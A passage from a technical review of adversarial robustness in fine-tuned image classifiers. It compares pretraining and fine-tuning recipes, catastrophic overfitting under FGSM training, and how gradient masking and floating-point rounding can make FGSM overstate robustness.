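When the pretrained network was already robust, the source of the final robustness depended on the fine-tuning method. Hua fine-tuned the same robust network on clean and on attacked images and compared the results. For full fine-tuning of a Swin transformer on Caltech256, 99% of the final robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. For linear probing, only 13% did, and the rest came from pretraining. Inherited robustness was less useful against attacks stronger than those used in pretraining. Pretraining used attacks of 4 brightness steps, and on Stanford Dogs, a set of dog breeds, adversarial linear probing scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at that budget. At 8 steps it scored 30.9%, behind four of the other five methods, although it had led them all at 4.

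A new final layer normally starts with random weights, and fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features while that layer is still learning. Hua therefore trains the final layer adversarially on its own before fine-tuning the whole network adversarially. This raised accuracy under PGD from 24.79% to 45.57% on Stanford Dogs, but by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10.

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* gives a different explanation for why ordinary networks do badly. It tracked clean accuracy during training and found that a fixed ε delays learning of the new task. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises in the first pass over the data. With attacks of 4 brightness steps, a Swin or ViT backbone began learning Caltech256 only at about pass 10 of 50, car models at about pass 25 and aircraft variants after pass 30. The later a network started learning, the more clean accuracy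 it lost, with a correlation above 90%. Attacks disrupt an ordinary network's features, so at first it can get almost no usable information about the labels from the training images.

If the early attacks cause the trouble, the engineer can leave them out at first. The proposed schedule sets ε to zero for the first 12 passes, raises it in a straight line until pass 37 and then holds it at the target:

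ε(t) = ε_target · (t − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ t < 37

With a target of 4 brightness steps, the attacks reach 1.6 steps at pass 22. The gradual increase is essential because accuracy collapsed when the researchers switched straight from zero to full strength, and it did not recover unless the switch came very early.

The table gives accuracy under a 10-step attack of 4 brightness steps for ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, from three kinds of pretraining.

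| Pretraining | ε in fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 4.50% | 61.54% | 43.20% |
| Ordinary | Scheduled | 38.00% | 61.45% | 57.70% |
| CLIP | Fixed | 2.50% | 42.13% | 1.60% |
| CLIP | Scheduled | 50.70% | 52.68% | 74.10% |
| Adversarial | Fixed | 62.00% | 67.11% | 68.40% |
| Adversarial | Scheduled | 49.70% | 66.89% | 63.90% |

On Aircraft and Cars, the fine-tuning recipe caused much of the weakness that had seemed to come from ordinary pretraining. Adversarial pretraining still gave the best result on Aircraft and Caltech256. On Cars, however, the CLIP network scored only 1.60% with a fixed ε but beat adversarial pretraining by 5.7 points with an ε schedule. Hua tested CLIP only with a fixed ε, so his negative result for it may not hold under a better recipe. The schedule lowered robustness for the adversarially pretrained networks, which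 did not need a gradual start.

The largest comparison gives stronger evidence against the need for robust pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 1,440 configurations: 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial losses and three fine-tuning procedures on each of six small datasets, with settings tuned separately for each. After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-Base with ordinary pretraining on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet ranked first among 80 combinations of network and loss, and the best robustly pretrained network ranked ninth. With only five passes, or with linear probing, robustly pretrained networks took the top three places.

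This would explain why Hendrycks and colleagues failed with ordinary pretraining while later work succeeded. Starting from a robust network reduces the training needed, which matters most when little training is possible. But procedures that use less compute were also less accurate. The best configuration with 50 passes of full fine-tuning averaged 66% accuracy over all datasets and tests, against about 41% with five passes and 43% with linear probing.

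The ranking somewhat favours ordinary networks. It combines accuracy on clean images, on blurred or noisy ones and under three kinds of attack, so a network can offset lower accuracy under attack with higher accuracy on the other images. The five robust networks were also trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, while the leaders were trained on far more data. Unlike the min-max objective, the winning loss, TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions, so the network can learn the task from clean images throughout training.

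In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (October 2026) revisited the parameter-efficient methods that had done badly when started from ordinary networks. Their ordinary networks again scored 0.00% under every attack at 8 brightness steps. They trained a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, on attacked images and recorded how strong the loss gradient was for each weight throughout training. The 5% of weights with the strongest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total. Their method takes the same measurement in one preliminary pass over the training images, selects the top 5% of weights within the main attention and feed-forward layers, and adversarially trains only those.

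On CIFAR-10, the sparse method reached 41.61% under AutoAttack, compared with 41.16% for full adversarial fine-tuning and 38.63% for LoRA. On two other transformers, it scored 1.1 to 2.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the attack. Its lead over LoRA was largest on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, where it scored 18.01% under 20-step PGD and LoRA scored 6.71%.

Robustness depended mostly on which weights were trained. Training a random 5% gave 11.92% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and training the 5% with the most influence on clean images gave 25.36%, compared with 44.41% for the weights selected under attack. Hua's parameter-efficient methods may therefore have failed because they could not change the right weights, rather than because they changed too few. The sparse method saves memory but not time, since it still computes every gradient before discarding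 most of them.

### FGSM in training and catastrophic overfitting

Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step reduces the compute needed for adversarial training. But when the network starts from random weights, this often fails because of catastrophic overfitting.

Early in FGSM adversarial training, the loss is roughly linear around each image, so the FGSM example is close to the worst permitted change, and learning to classify it correctly also makes the network more robust to other attacks. But the training uses only one altered version of each image, a full step of ε away. The network can lower its training loss by classifying that version correctly while remaining vulnerable to smaller changes in the same direction.

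Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1, rises to 2.5 when the attacker moves 4 brightness steps along the FGSM direction, and falls back to 0.2 at 8 steps. FGSM with ε = 8 jumps over the peak to a point where the network still gives the correct class a probability of 82%. PGD, moving 2 steps at a time, climbs to the peak, where the probability is 8%. Training that uses only FGSM computes the loss at 8 steps, where it is low, so it does not push the network to remove the peak. Once the loss surface has this shape for most images, accuracy under PGD drops abruptly to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high, which is an extreme case of gradient masking.

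One of the networks Davchev and colleagues trained from scratch has this profile. After FGSM training, it scored 87.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 88.5% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD. It did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests a second fault, label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label, and a network trained on such images can learn to infer the label from it. When the researchers computed the perturbations from the network's predicted label instead, accuracy fell to 78.6% under FGSM and rose to 13.5% under PGD.

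Robustness learned from FGSM also transferred poorly. After the last block was retrained on clean images, the network with an FGSM-trained source scored 43.3% under FGSM but only 2.4% under PGD. With a PGD-trained source, the figures were 26.2% and 12.5%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have wrongly favored the FGSM-trained source, despite its much lower score under PGD.

Zhao and Bagchi found FGSM training far more stable in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. They fine-tuned Swin and ViT transformers on five datasets with four methods, including full fine-tuning and linear probing. None of these networks suffered catastrophic overfitting at ε = 4 or ε = 8, measured in pixel brightness levels, while a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch with FGSM at ε = 8 ended with almost no accuracy under PGD. For the Swin transformer, FGSM training took a quarter of the time of PGD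 training, and average accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 0.39 points lower at ε = 4 and 1.39 points lower at ε = 8. For the ViT, the gap at ε = 8 was 1.85 points. They also tested the Swin transformer with AutoAttack on two datasets and found average gaps of half a point or less.

FGSM adversarial training was even more stable when fewer weights were trainable. Full fine-tuning broke down at ε = 16, but linear probing remained stable at ε = 32. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that a network that can barely change its features can't distort its loss surface enough to mask its weaknesses from the attack. Fixes that help when training from scratch, such as a penalty for gradients that change direction near an image, did not help here, and that penalty increased training time by 51%.

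Zhao and Bagchi's pretrained networks had all been adversarially trained on ImageNet, and that may matter more than the fine-tuning. Davchev and colleagues started with an ordinary CIFAR-100 network and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10, using FGSM with perturbations of about 8 brightness steps. It scored 78.4% under FGSM but 1.8% under PGD. Starting from a network trained on FGSM examples did no better, with scores of 72.3% and 1.5%. These networks are much smaller than Zhao and Bagchi's, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that FGSM is a safe way to save training time only for a network already trained to resist a stronger attack. An engineer who fine-tunes an ordinary public network with FGSM to save time should at least check the result with PGD.

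## Why the studies disagree: data, source task and fine-tuning procedure

The 2020 and 2023 experiments have little in common beyond the attack, but the main networks in both were trained only on clean images, so adversarial training can't explain their opposite results.

| | *Two Sides of the Same Coin* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Small sets of digits or natural images, such as SVHN | ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes |
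| Target data | Small sets of digits or natural images, such as MNIST | Five photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and synthetic letters |
| Target training images | 74 to about 4,800, and 50 in one ablation | About 1,000 (Flowers) to 76,000 (Food) in the standard splits |
| Image size | 32 by 32 pixels | Probably 224 by 224, the usual size for ImageNet networks |
| Architecture | 5-layer network and 28-10 wide residual network | ResNet-18, with further runs on ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 |
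| FGSM budget in brightness steps | 16 in the main result | 0.5 and 2 |
| Choice of settings | Best clean accuracy, before any attack | Best accuracy over several learning rates and optimisers |
| Scratch model, clean accuracy | 91.6% with 50 target images | 60.6% (Pets) to 100% (Alphabet) |

The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them isn't enough to isolate the cause of their disagreement. But the published numbers make some explanations less likely than others.

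### The budget and the size of the images

The difference in perturbation budget is an obvious possible reason for the disagreement, because 16 brightness steps is 32 times half a step. Results from the 2023 study confirm that its budgets are measured in brightness steps. Under ten iterations of PGD at ε = 2.0, Zhang and colleagues' models trained from scratch classified 39.31% of Flowers and 95.73% of Alphabet correctly, which would be impossible if that budget let the attacker turn any picture into any other. An ordinary image file can't store half a brightness step, so a real attacker would have to feed the altered numbers straight into the network.

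The budgets differ in effect by less than their ratio of 32, because larger images give the attacker more values to change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 has 150,528. If a linear unit's weight vector stays the same length as the number of inputs n grows, the average weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the effect of FGSM grows with ε√n. This product is about 887 for the 2020 study (16 × 55.4) and 194 for the 2023 study (0.5 × 388), a ratio of 4.6. Deep networks aren't linear units, so this is only a rough guide.

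The 2023 results give no reason to expect fine-tuned models to overtake scratch models at 16 steps. If larger budgets favoured fine-tuned models, the scratch models' lead should shrink and then reverse as ε grows. Between half a step and 2 steps, the lead shrank on five of the seven datasets, but on those five both models had few correct answers left at 2 steps. On the other two, the scratch model still did well at 2 steps, and its lead grew from 16.2 to 29.1 points on Flowers and from 24.0 to 44.2 on Alphabet.

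The two MNIST models that HKUST-KnowComp released with its code allow the reverse check. With eps set to 1, the attack on both would probably use a perturbation of half a brightness step, the main budget of the 2023 study.

### Similar sources and easy sources

Both studies found that fine-tuned models were more robust when the source data resembled the target data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tested this by changing the source data, while Zhang and colleagues measured how much each target dataset differed from ImageNet. These comparisons are only between fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning from a similar source makes a model more robust than training from scratch or only reduces the loss of robustness.

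Zhang and colleagues blame hard source tasks and small pretrained networks for the fragile features that fine-tuning carries over. Their ResNet-18 had about 12 million weights and had to separate a thousand ImageNet classes. The 2020 transfer from SVHN to MNIST used a 28-10 wide residual network with about 36 million weights, and its source task was easy, with only ten digit classes, as well as similar to the target task. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the 2020 networks should have carried over relatively few fragile features. The two papers' conclusions conflict, but their findings about what makes a fine-tuned model robust are mostly compatible.

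In the 2023 study, fine-tuning reduced accuracy under FGSM more on CIFAR-10 than on any other dataset, even though CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as dogs, trucks and ships, have close counterparts in ImageNet. The reason may be that its 32-by-32-pixel images become blurred, and unlike anything in ImageNet, when they are enlarged to the size an ImageNet network expects. Nern and colleagues found that even a robust ImageNet network's features were about 12 times as sensitive to attack on enlarged CIFAR-10 images as on ImageNet photographs.

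Alphabet and MNIST are the most similar targets in the two studies, because both consist of simple characters. On Alphabet, with 26,000 training images, the model trained from scratch classified 99.87% correctly under FGSM, so fine-tuning could hardly have improved on it. On MNIST, with a small target set and a much larger perturbation budget, the model trained from scratch classified only 50.86% correctly, so fine-tuning could have improved accuracy much more.

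### The strength of the scratch model

This contrast suggests that fine-tuning may help robustness when a model trained from scratch has too little target data, and harm it when that model is already strong. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither one established it. Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet fit the second part of the hypothesis.

Their seven datasets allow a partial test of the whole explanation, because the scratch models' clean accuracy ranged from low to perfect. The table orders the datasets by that accuracy. The other columns give the percentage-point change from the scratch model to the fully fine-tuned one, with an FGSM perturbation of half a brightness step.

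| Dataset | Scratch model, clean | Change in clean accuracy | Change in accuracy under FGSM | Change in share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% | +29.2 | −11.9 | −33.7 |
| Flowers | 61.3% | +30.7 | −16.2 | −47.7 |
| Food | 74.5% | +4.4 | −16.7 | −23.3 |
| Cars | 74.5% | +6.7 | −27.1 | −39.2 |
| NICO | 81.3% | +13.0 | −12.9 | −22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | +0.1 | −38.6 | −40.5 |
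| Alphabet | 100.0% | −0.1 | −24.0 | −24.0 |

The loss of accuracy under FGSM tends to be larger where the scratch model is stronger. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.64, but with seven datasets that could still be chance. The trend disappears in the last column, where the correlation is −0.21. So a weak scratch model seems to reduce the loss only because fine-tuning then adds many new correct answers, some of which survive the attack, and not because each correct answer is more likely to survive.

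A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that the fine-tuned model lost on every dataset, including the two where the scratch model classified only about 61% of clean images correctly. The standard training split of Flowers has ten pictures per class, not many more than the seven or so in the smallest 2020 target set. If a shortage of target data were enough to make fine-tuning help, it should have helped there. One hint in the hypothesis's favour is that the fine-tuned model beat the scratch model under AutoAttack on Flowers, by 11.35% to 3.48%, though it did so on no other dataset.

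Fine-tuned networks aren't always less robust than strong models trained from scratch. With plenty of target images, Davchev and colleagues found little difference between the two under FGSM, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pretraining improved robustness.

The studies disagree partly because having little training data is different from having low clean accuracy. In the 2020 ablation, the scratch model reached 91.59% on clean images after training on only 50, so the task must have been easy. The Flowers scratch model had about twenty times as many images and reached 61.29%. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem applies most naturally to cases like the ablation, where a network has enough examples to classify clean images but too few to do so robustly. The Flowers model lacked accuracy more than robustness, since 90% of its correct answers stayed correct under FGSM at the small budget.

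Scarce target data probably makes a gain in robustness from fine-tuning more likely, but the source task and the size of the network seem to matter more. A ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights did worse under FGSM than the same network trained from scratch on all seven datasets, however strong the baseline was. The reported gains come from easier source tasks, or from larger networks trained on much more data. An experimenter could separate the effects of target-set size and source task by fine-tuning one architecture on MNIST from both SVHN and ImageNet weights, while increasing the number of target images from 50 to 50,000. If scarce data explains the gains, both fine-tuned models should be more robust than the one trained from scratch at 50 images and lose that lead as the target set grows. If the source task matters more, the SVHN model should stay ahead of the ImageNet model at every size.

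### When training stops

Researchers who choose settings by clean accuracy also indirectly choose how long the network trains on the target data. Training length can change the result, because in Li and colleagues' experiments, robustness rose and then fell during fine-tuning.

They started every network from the same vision transformer, ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species) or Stanford Dogs (about 22,000 photographs of 120 breeds). The attack was PGD with 15 iterations of a quarter of a brightness level each, within a total budget of one level. They ran it every 50 training steps up to step 700, then every 1,000 steps up to step 3,000, and every 6,000 after that. Measuring once per pass over the data, as many researchers do, would have been too infrequent to follow the early rise.

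On Caltech256, accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%. At the end, only about 11% of the network's correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with at least 28% at the peak, assuming clean accuracy was no higher than 90% at that point.

Suppose a model trained from scratch scored 15% under the same attack. Two researchers studying the same fine-tuning run could then reach opposite conclusions, because the fine-tuned model would look more robust than the scratch model at step 400 and less robust at convergence.

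Continued fine-tuning reduces robustness more on some target datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, robustness held fairly steady while clean accuracy gained its last 2 points. On Caltech256, CUB200 and Stanford Dogs, robustness fell sharply as clean accuracy came within 10 points of its final value. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. ImageNet-21k places all the CUB200 species under the broad category of birds, so the network has to learn finer details to tell the 200 species apart, and those details are easier to disturb.

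Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to have caused the late decline in robustness on Caltech256. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested it on others, such as sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose, levelled off, and fell only slightly after convergence. The decline on Caltech256 therefore seems specific to adversarial images.

Differences in when fine-tuning stopped could explain part of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2023 studies. A network fine-tuned on 74 images probably reaches its best clean accuracy after few updates, perhaps near its peak robustness, while one fine-tuned on 50,000 images can keep improving for much longer. This is a conjecture, and one of Zhang and colleagues' results counts against it for ImageNet networks. The adversarial pattern they made for their finished Alphabet model already fooled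 the same network near the start of fine-tuning, so stopping early would not have removed that weakness.

### Which weights change

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods over the whole course of training by plotting each saved version of a network by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The versions that no other version beat on both measures form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Each method's score is the area under this curve. Both accuracies run from 0 to 1, so a perfect method would score 1.

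For example, suppose the frontier has an early version with 80% clean accuracy and 25% accuracy under attack, and a final version with 90% and 10%. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.22, while the final version alone would give only 0.09. A high score can therefore come from an early version, even though an engineer who trains to convergence would never use it.

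The table shows the scores and the share of the network's weights that each method trains. Li and colleagues list these shares in an appendix.

| Method | Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
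| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, scored 81.5% above the average of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter scored highest on the other three datasets, at 24% above the average on Caltech256, 34.6% on CUB200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. These percentages follow from the paper's scores, but its text swaps the two CIFAR figures, and also those for Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs.

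Li and colleagues conclude that changing the biases works best for simple tasks and that changing the layers around attention works best for complex ones. The scores only weakly support the claim about complex tasks. Compacter beat BitFit by 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and LoRA and adapters, which also work in or around the attention layers, had the two lowest scores on Caltech256.

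The number of trained weights fits the results on the harder datasets somewhat better. BitFit, Compacter and (IA)³ each train less than 0.2% of the weights but spread the changes through the network, and they took the top three places on Caltech256 and CUB200. Linear probing trains even fewer weights, all of them in the final layer. The pattern does not hold on the CIFAR datasets, where LoRA beat both Compacter and (IA)³.

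The learning rates add some doubt about the ranking. The appendix lists rates of 0.00001 or lower for BitFit and linear probing in the adversarial tests, 50 to 200 times lower than in the tests on unfamiliar styles. If those figures aren't misprints, BitFit changed slowly enough for the frequent early measurements to catch it near its peak, which would have raised its score. Linear probing may have trained too little.

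Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on all five datasets, as it had for Zhang and colleagues. But the study can't extend their main comparison because it includes no network trained from scratch. Compacter's score of 0.34 on Caltech256 could be higher or lower than such a network's. A fair baseline would also be hard to build. A vision transformer of this size would probably learn poorly from random weights on about 30,000 photographs, and a convolutional network would differ in architecture as well as pretraining.

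The study also shows no clear trend for very large target datasets. Li and colleagues tried Places365, which has about 1.8 million scene images, but the networks reached only about 50% accuracy on clean images and 5% under attack, too low to reveal a trend.

### The linear model

The linear model that Li and colleagues offer in support of their hypothesis fails because of an error in a variance. In the model, each image has a label y of +1 or −1, one robust feature and d weak features. Each weak feature is a normally distributed number with mean ηy and variance 1, independent of the others. The pretrained classifier gives every weak feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of those weights. The score is therefore

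score = (1/d) · [2 · (sum of the k changed features) + (sum of the other d − k)]

and the classifier answers +1 when the score is positive. For an image with y = +1, the mean score is η(d + k)/d. Doubling a random number multiplies its variance by four, so the changed features contribute 4k/d² to the variance and the others (d − k)/d²:

variance = (d + 3k)/d²

Li and colleagues instead use (d + k)/d², which would be right for d + k independent features, but the model has only d.

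For 99% accuracy, the mean score has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero. With the correct variance, that requires

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

The required η is 2.33/√d both with no fine-tuning (k = 0) and with full fine-tuning (k = d). For d = 10,000, this is 0.0233, while Li and colleagues' formula lowers it to 0.0165 for full fine-tuning. Between the two extremes, the required η rises slightly, peaking at 0.0247 when a third of the weights change. Partial fine-tuning in this model therefore needs slightly stronger features, whereas Li and colleagues' formula implies that weaker ones are enough.

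The argument still fails under attack. An attacker who can move every weak feature by ε against the label replaces η with η − ε in the mean and doesn't change the variance. Once ε exceeds η, the classifier is wrong more often than right for any k.

Even with the correct variance, the model couldn't show fine-tuning eroding robustness from pretraining, because its classifier gives the robust feature a weight of zero both before and after fine-tuning.

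Li and colleagues also infer from the model that simpler target tasks, represented by a smaller d, should give more robust networks, but their own scores don't show this. Full fine-tuning scored 0.11 on CIFAR-10, which they treat as the simplest task, and 0.26 on Caltech256, which has 256 categories. Image size may be partly responsible, because CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 pixels and the transformer takes images of 224 by 224. If the attack runs on the enlarged images, it can add detail too fine for the originals to contain.

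## How FGSM can overstate robustness

The comparisons so far are based on how many images each network still classifies correctly after an FGSM attack. A network may classify an attacked image correctly because no permitted change would fool it, or because FGSM's single step along the signs of the gradient missed a change that would. If FGSM misses such changes more often on one network than on the other, the comparison can rank their robustness wrongly even when every published figure is accurate.

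Gradient masking is the main reason FGSM misses adversarial examples that exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it broadly as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by making it too small, too noisy or point the wrong way. This can happen unintentionally. Adversarial examples remain as close to the image as before, but the attack no longer finds them.

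FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient does not in itself weaken the attack. The attack fails if the gradient rounds to zero or describes the loss only very close to the image.

### Why confident networks have small gradients

Write z₁, …, z_K for the logits, the scores that a network gives to its K classes, and p₁, …, p_K for the probabilities that softmax makes from them. For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss is

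L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of L with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, p_k. For the correct class it is p_y − 1. If e_y is the label written as a list, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, then the gradient with respect to the logits is simply p − e_y, the prediction minus the label. The logits depend on the pixels through the Jacobian J, a table whose entry in row k and column i is the rate at which z_k changes with pixel i. By the chain rule,

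∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

J measures how much the scores change when the pixels change, and p − e_y measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.99%, the absolute values in p − e_y add up to only 0.0002, so the gradient can be tiny even if the entries of J are large.

With two classes, the expression becomes simpler. Let m be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other one's. Then

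∇ₓL = −∇ₓm / (1 + exp(m))

The factor 1/(1 + exp(m)) is the probability of the wrong class. It is positive and the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change the sign of any component of the gradient. The FGSM image is therefore x − ε · sign(∇ₓm), however confident the network is.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the L1 norm of its gradient, ∇ₓm, is 100, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The wrong class has a probability of 0.119, so the L1 norm of the loss gradient is 11.9. Multiplying every logit by 5 raises the margin to 10 and the norm of its gradient to 500, but lowers the wrong class's probability to 0.000045. The norm of the loss gradient falls to 0.023, about 525 times smaller than before. The rescaled network still assigns every image the same class as the original does, and FGSM produces the same altered image for both. If the margin is roughly linear, a step of ε = 0.03 takes the original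 margin from 2 to −1 and the rescaled one from 10 to −5, so both networks misclassify the altered image.

A linear estimate of the loss does not show this. For the rescaled network, it predicts a rise of 0.03 × 0.023, or about 0.0007, but the loss actually rises to about 5. Cross-entropy is almost flat while the margin is large and rises steeply once the margin is gone. The small loss gradients in the histograms of *Two Sides of the Same Coin* therefore do not prove robustness.

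With three or more classes, rescaling the logits can also change the FGSM image, because it changes how much weight each wrong class gets. If one wrong class has a logit 1 higher than another's, it gets 2.7 times as much weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that ratio to about 22,000, and the attack then pushes the image almost entirely toward the wrong class with the highest logit.

A better measure of robustness divides the margin by the L1 norm of the margin's own gradient:

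ε* ≈ m / ‖∇ₓm‖₁

Under a linear approximation, FGSM lowers the margin m by ε‖∇ₓm‖₁, so the predicted class changes at a budget of ε* = m/‖∇ₓm‖₁. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant scales m and ‖∇ₓm‖₁ equally, so ε* doesn't change. With more than two classes, ε* is the smallest of the ratios computed for each rival class.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 10 |
| L1 norm of the margin's gradient | 100 | 1,000 |
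| L1 norm of the loss gradient | 11.9 | 0.045 |
| Estimated budget needed, ε* | 0.020 (5.1 brightness steps) | 0.010 (2.6 brightness steps) |

Network B's loss gradient is about 260 times smaller than network A's, but an attacker can fool B with a perturbation half as large. With a perturbation of 4 brightness steps, A's margin is still about 0.4, while B's has fallen to about −5.7.

This ratio is still only an estimate, since it uses the gradient at a single point. CLEVER, a more elaborate score, also uses gradients to estimate how large a change an attacker needs. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* found that masking makes this estimate too high, just as it makes gradient attacks overstate robustness, so the score is not a true lower bound.

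### When the gradient rounds to zero

Rescaling leaves the two-class FGSM image unchanged only in exact arithmetic. Networks usually compute in 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the logit gap. Once m exceeds about 17, exp(−m) is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the computer rounds the denominator to exactly 1. The computed p_y is then also 1, so the correct class's term in the gradient, p_y − 1, is zero.

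The wrong class's term stays nonzero at higher confidence than the correct class's term, because a 32-bit floating-point number can be extremely small but is lost to rounding when added to a much larger one. FGSM therefore still receives a gradient, but without the correct class's term it can point the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the correct class's logit at a rate of 0.5 and the wrong class's at a rate of 0.2. Brightening the pixel lowers the loss, so the attacker should darken it. With the correct class's term gone, only the 0.2 remains, and FGSM brightens the pixel.

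At still larger gaps, the rival's probability rounds to zero as well. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number with full precision is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a gap of about 87. Subnormal numbers, which have less precision, extend the range to 1.40 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or a gap of about 103. Beyond that, every entry of the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original photograph, which the experimenter records as having survived the attack.

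This failure once made a weak defence look strong. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the class probabilities of a first network of the same size. Both networks train with their logits divided by a temperature, such as 100, and the finished network runs without the division. The success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on one dataset and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another, and the gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

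Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the size of the logits. Dividing the logits by 100 during training made the network produce logits about 100 times larger, so removing the division afterwards left it almost totally confident in its predictions. On handwritten digits, the absolute values of its logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before computing gradients and made two small changes to how the attack selected pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images with an ordinary network, so the defence gave no added protection against it.

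*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that FGSM failed at first because the gradients were almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T did not make the attack succeed, and the paper could not explain why. The paper's own attacks, which take many steps, succeeded on every image. A single step may have been too crude even with usable gradients. On ordinary networks, with an average choice of target class, FGSM reached the target for only 42% of digits and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, however large the perturbation budget, while its iterative version reached it every time.

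For years, known cases of masking came from networks with some added defence, which most networks in the fine-tuning studies lacked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary convolutional networks they had trained to tell filled ballot bubbles from empty ones. One mark produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and a gradient of exactly zero. A similar-looking mark of the same class had a gap of 36.6 and a gradient that was tiny but not zero.

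They attacked two versions of a 20-layer residual network, one trained only on clear marks and blanks and the other also trained on ambiguous marks. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, they used Auto-PGD, the form of PGD in AutoAttack, to maximise the difference between the two logits instead of cross-entropy. Computing this difference needs no exponentials.

| Training images | Budget in brightness steps | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD on logits |
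|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 16 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Clear only | 64 | 50.0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Clear only | 255 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clear and ambiguous | 4 | 72.1 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Clear and ambiguous | 64 | 64.2 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Clear and ambiguous | 255 | 48.0 | 16.6 | 0 |

For the network that also trained on ambiguous marks, accuracy under FGSM was 72.1% at 4 brightness steps, when the true figure was zero. For the other network, FGSM matched the repaired attack, while PGD never fooled the network. The FGSM result is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where each of 1,000 clear images had a zero gradient at the first step of an attack on this network. Zero gradients should have left the FGSM images unchanged too. The two experiments may have computed their gradients differently.

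The repair for three or more classes is the difference of logits ratio, the scale-free loss that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

PGD was ineffective against one published CIFAR-10 defence because the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's predictions, made PGD work and revealed a much lower accuracy. An attack can avoid this problem by using a loss in which any constant that multiplies all the logits cancels out.

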